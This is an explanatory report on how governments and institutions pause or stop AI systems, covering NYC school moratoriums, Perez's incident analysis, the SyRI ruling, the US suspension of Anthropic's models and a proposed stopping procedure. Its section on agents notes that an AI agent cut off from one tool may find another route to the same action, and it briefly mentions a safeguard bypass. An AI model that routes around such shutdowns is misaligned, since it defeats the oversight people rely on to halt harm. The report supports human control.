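New York City's schools have halted student use of AI twice. They blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, but by May the schools chancellor was ready to embrace it (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026). In June 2026, 29 of the 51 city council members asked for a new pause. They thought the city had not involved parents and teachers enough in its AI guidance, and that the guidance did not address student privacy (GovTech, *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption*, 2026). Parents and advocates also delivered a petition with more than 2,200 signatures for a two-year moratorium (Bamberger, *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*).

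On 2 September New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI that students use themselves, from the city's classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when most pupils are 13 or 14. Nearly 600,000 children are in these grades, about two-thirds of the total (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The city also banned companion chatbots in every grade (Fortune, *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school*, 2026). Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits younger pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2026).

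Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. Each high school may run pilots in up to five classes, using tools the city has vetted. *NYC schools ban student use of generative AI in classrooms* (Quinlan, 2026) explains that a new coalition of students, parents, educators and outside experts will study the effects of the ban and the pilots. But days before term began, the city had not said exactly which tools it was banning, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

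The year may not produce the evidence that Mamdani says is missing. If no child below ninth grade uses the tools, the coalition cannot learn from the city's own schools whether the tools help younger children. Results from 16-year-olds in supervised pilots may not apply to eight-year-olds. The city could allow a small randomised trial in the lower grades or rely on independent research from elsewhere. Otherwise, when it has to decide next summer, it will know little more than it did in September.

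### Whether the 2023 open letter influenced these halts

Maine acted three months after the open letter and chose the same minimum length, six months, but this may be a coincidence. MaineIT cited guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and did not mention the letter. Press accounts of Costa's memo don't mention the letter, and New York officials gave other reasons for their moratorium. The letter's signatories in 2023 were concerned with training more powerful models, whereas these officials wanted to protect government data or children. Officials may well have known of the letter, but their stated reasons do not show that it influenced them.

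### Four questions about stopping a system

People often imagine that stopping AI requires a reliable off switch. In Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez argues that it also requires institutions, and proposes four questions about any stop:

- What can anyone interrupt, how quickly, and what harm might the interruption do?
- Who may order a stop, and over whose objection?
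- What evidence is enough to justify it?
- Whose knowledge counts when people disagree about that evidence?

An escalator is simple to stop. Anyone can see that a passenger is trapped and may press the red button, and stopping is usually safe. Even so, in February 2026 riders at a station near Boston passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, and he died ten days later. A chemical plant is harder to stop. An abrupt halt can cause an explosion or release toxic gas, so trained operators have to shut it down in a set order.

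A benefits system is more like the chemical plant. Suppose software calculates payments and also scores claimants for fraud. If an official switches it all off, honest people lose their income. The official needs to be able to stop the fraud scores while payments continue, which is possible only if the designers kept the two functions separate. Evidence of harm may also be scattered. A claimant knows her own case is wrong, a caseworker may notice a pattern, and only the supplier may know that it changed the model last month.

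AI agents are also harder to switch off, because different companies may control the model, the program that directs it, and the servers they run on. If the supplier stops the model from producing new output, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the agency cuts off one tool, the agent may find another way to do the same thing. Stopping an agent also does not recall letters it has sent or payments it has made. These problems matter most for governments that plan to rely heavily on agents, such as that of the United Arab Emirates.

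### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system.

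Institutions carried out most of the 241 stops. Companies and other private organisations halted a system in 76 cases, agencies or executives in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. The other 32 systems stopped because of a built-in technical cut-off.

Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 involved a stop that was available but that nobody used. In the other 632 a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing. Which one was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm:

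| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share that was legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Many of the physical cases involved vehicles or robots, for which nobody had yet built a system that could recognise the danger in time. Others involved chatbots, mostly after self-harm or bad medical advice. COMPAS, the sentencing risk score, is an example of missing legal authority. Critics documented its errors and racial disparities, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it. An agency can normally stop using its own software without anyone's permission, but usually nobody outside the agency can make it stop.

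### How far to trust the coding

One scholar used language models to code far more cases than would otherwise have been practical, but the models' answers were not always consistent. The two models gave the same answer on what had stopped a system in about 80 percent of cases, and on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 percent. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, since most incidents had no stop. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second.

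Perez settled disagreements between the models with rules fixed before applying them to the full set, and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, most of them difficult, and changed five. There is no measure of how often the models agreed on whether the missing element was legal or technical, although the table depends on that judgement. The coding rules also counted deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, which raises the legal share for every kind of harm except physical.

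The definition of a stop is another problem. A security robot in a California shopping mall hit a small child in 2016, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete, but does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The 80 percent figure therefore does not mean that four in five harmful systems are still running.

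The database also covers only reported incidents, many of them deepfakes and misinformation, and it may miss systems that an agency quietly switches off in time. The figure is therefore not a failure rate for government systems. The finding that institutions stop systems more often than built-in switches do is more reliable, because the difference is so large.

### Forty instruments, seven with binding requirements

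Perez also examined forty laws, standards and corporate policies on AI, mainly from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. Only three of the seven apply to a system while it is running: the European Union's AI Act, an older Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's AI law.

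Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a public body will have to suspend such a system if it has reason to think using the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But the body itself decides whether it has such a reason, and it depends on the supplier for much of the relevant information. Regulators can order a system off the market, but they cannot use the stop button that the Act requires designers to provide. Vietnam goes further by letting its agencies require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

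None of the forty that Perez lists specifies who may approve a system's return to service or what evidence they need. The US memorandum M-25-21, which is not on the list, partly fills this gap for federal agencies, because its minimum safeguards are also the conditions for restarting a system.

### Why governments cancelled systems

In 2022 Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab published *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems*, which identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Agencies often concluded that a system did not work well enough to keep. In other cases they acted after lawsuits, critical press investigations, protests or political intervention, often several of these at once.

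The London borough of Hackney dropped a system meant to predict which families would need help from social services, because poor data kept it from delivering the expected benefits. In August 2020, the British Home Office abandoned a tool that sorted visa applications partly by nationality, before a court could rule on a legal challenge. Hackney could discover the problem from its own results, but the Home Office had a reason to keep its tool as long as it saved time, and the applicants it disadvantaged could not see how it had sorted them. A list of cancelled systems is not enough to estimate what share of bad systems governments cancel, but governments cancelled some of those listed only after outsiders had found out how they worked.

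### How a Dutch court stopped SyRI

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let Dutch authorities combine records on work, taxes, benefits, housing, debts and much else to identify people who might be committing fraud. Authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind the system violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

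The court accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology for it. But it found that the law did not strike a fair balance between this aim and the intrusion on privacy. The government would not disclose the risk model or the indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. As a result, neither the court nor the people affected could check how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated. The state also did not automatically tell people that it had marked them as a risk.

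The claimants therefore won without proving how often SyRI was wrong. This precedent is useful to anyone challenging a secret system, because outsiders usually cannot measure its error rate. In Perez's terms, the court refused to let the government's private knowledge decide the case. However, the ruling came more than five years after parliament passed the law, and it concerned only one legal basis. The government did not appeal, but in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another law, which critics called "Super SyRI", on data sharing between agencies.

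### The sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, offices using two Anthropic models lost access to them because of a decision made elsewhere. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

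The department used its power over exports, but it never published the directive or explained its exact legal basis. Most of what is known about the directive's terms comes from Anthropic. The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. An executive order on AI, signed a week earlier, gave no official the power to order such a halt.

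Anthropic then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass, and the government checked the result. Restrictions began to ease in late June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, nineteen days after its withdrawal. The two sides had improvised a restart test in which the developer repairs the specific fault, someone else confirms the repair, and access returns in stages, though blocking one bypass does not rule out others.

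Fable 5 was available for only three days, so few customers can have come to rely on it. The same order would have done far more damage if the model had been in service for two years. A benefits office might have had an hour and a half to find another way to process claims, even if its own system had caused no problems. An older model from the same company might have served as a substitute, but only if the office had already tested it on its own cases.

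### Why agencies fail to stop a system

Supplier lock-in makes it hard for an agency to stop using AI on its own terms. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that five of the cities could not develop AI themselves. Employees said they had little leverage over suppliers and less information than the suppliers had. Free or very cheap tools could also avoid the checks that usually come with a purchase, which makes them hard to stop because the agency may not know its staff are using them.

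Johnson and colleagues studied buying AI rather than ending its use, but an agency with little leverage over its supplier is likely to have problems with both. If only the supplier can export the case records in a usable form, the agency may lose them when it cancels the contract. If the supplier also runs the payment system, the agency may have to keep paying for the harmful part to keep the rest. These problems are easiest to solve before the agency signs, when it can ask for separate controls over each function, copies of its records in an open format, and the supplier's help during a shutdown.

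Another problem is that the people who could take over from the AI may no longer know how to do the work. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues offers some evidence of this from medicine. It examined experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28 percent of patients before AI was introduced, but in 22 percent when they later worked without it. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Caseworkers who have spent two years approving a program's proposals could similarly lose some of their judgement.

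Staff numbers matter as much as skill. Suppose an office receives 5,000 claims a month, software decides 4,000 of them, and ten caseworkers handle the rest. If a claim takes an hour and each caseworker has 130 working hours a month, the ten can decide at most 1,300 claims without the software. The queue would grow by 3,700 claims a month and reach 11,100 after a three-month stop. Deciding every claim by hand would take about 38 caseworkers. A manager who foresees this queue has a strong reason to call the evidence of harm inconclusive.

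A government can stop using an automated system more quickly if it already has a fallback, as England did when grading students in 2020. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, so the regulator used a statistical formula to adjust the grades teachers had proposed. The formula lowered nearly 40 percent of A-level grades, which universities use to decide admissions. Four days after the results were published, the government gave in to protests and let students keep their teachers' grades if these were higher. It could act so quickly because schools had already submitted those grades. But universities had begun filling their places, so the reversal did not undo all the harm.

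### A procedure for stopping

An agency should settle the following points before a system goes live, because it will have little time and many reasons to delay once something goes wrong.

1. Give one named official the power to order a stop, with a deputy for nights and holidays. This person should not run the project or answer for its savings. Caseworkers and claimants need a direct way to reach them, and an outside body, such as an ombudsman or regulator, should be able to order a stop if the official refuses. The order should also identify which functions must stop and which, such as regular payments, must continue.

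2. Write down the evidence that will trigger a stop. Suppose testing showed that 3 percent of a system's refusals were wrong. Each month specialists could recheck 200 randomly chosen refusals, and the official would suspend automatic refusals if 12 or more were wrong. If the true rate stayed at 3 percent, chance alone would set off this trigger about once every four or five years. If the rate jumped to 10 percent, the first monthly check would detect it about 98 percent of the time. A single grave error, such as cutting off a whole category of disabled people, should also be enough. Written rules still need someone to enforce them. Perez cites research showing that pilots abort only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to do so.

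3. Keep enough trained staff, and paper forms or a simple separate database, to provide a minimum service. Perez proposes that institutions such as hospitals, banks and utilities have a legal duty to maintain such a minimum during an AI failure. For a benefits office, this could mean continuing existing payments, handling emergency claims by hand and making provisional payments on the rest. Staff should regularly decide some cases without the software and practise a full shutdown once a year. The exercise would show whether the ten caseworkers can cope and how many more the office must be able to borrow.

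4. Preserve the records before anyone changes or deletes the system. Investigators will need the version of the model, the data it received, its outputs, the letters it sent and any decisions by staff to overrule it. Cutting the power can damage these logs, and a supplier may overwrite a faulty model with a new one. The agency should therefore store copies where neither the supplier nor an AI agent can alter them. For actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file or collecting a debt, it can also build in a delay, so that an official has time to step in.

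5. Find and compensate the people the system harmed without waiting for them to appeal. The agency should work out when the fault began, recheck every decision it could have affected, and suspend debt collection in the meantime. If the fault lasted four months and the system refused 500 claims a month, staff would have 2,000 files to review. Michigan's review of unappealed fraud findings is a precedent. Repaying the money is often not enough, since people may also need a corrected record or help with the debts they ran up while they waited.

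6. Set the restart test, and decide who will judge it. The repaired system should first run on closed cases, including the ones it got wrong and a fresh random sample, since a supplier can fix the known errors and introduce others. Someone who neither built nor bought the system should check the results and publish the reasons for the decision. The system can then return in stages, starting with approvals. If it has not passed by a fixed date, the agency should end the contract and hire staff for the work, so that a temporary stop does not leave claimants waiting indefinitely for a repair.
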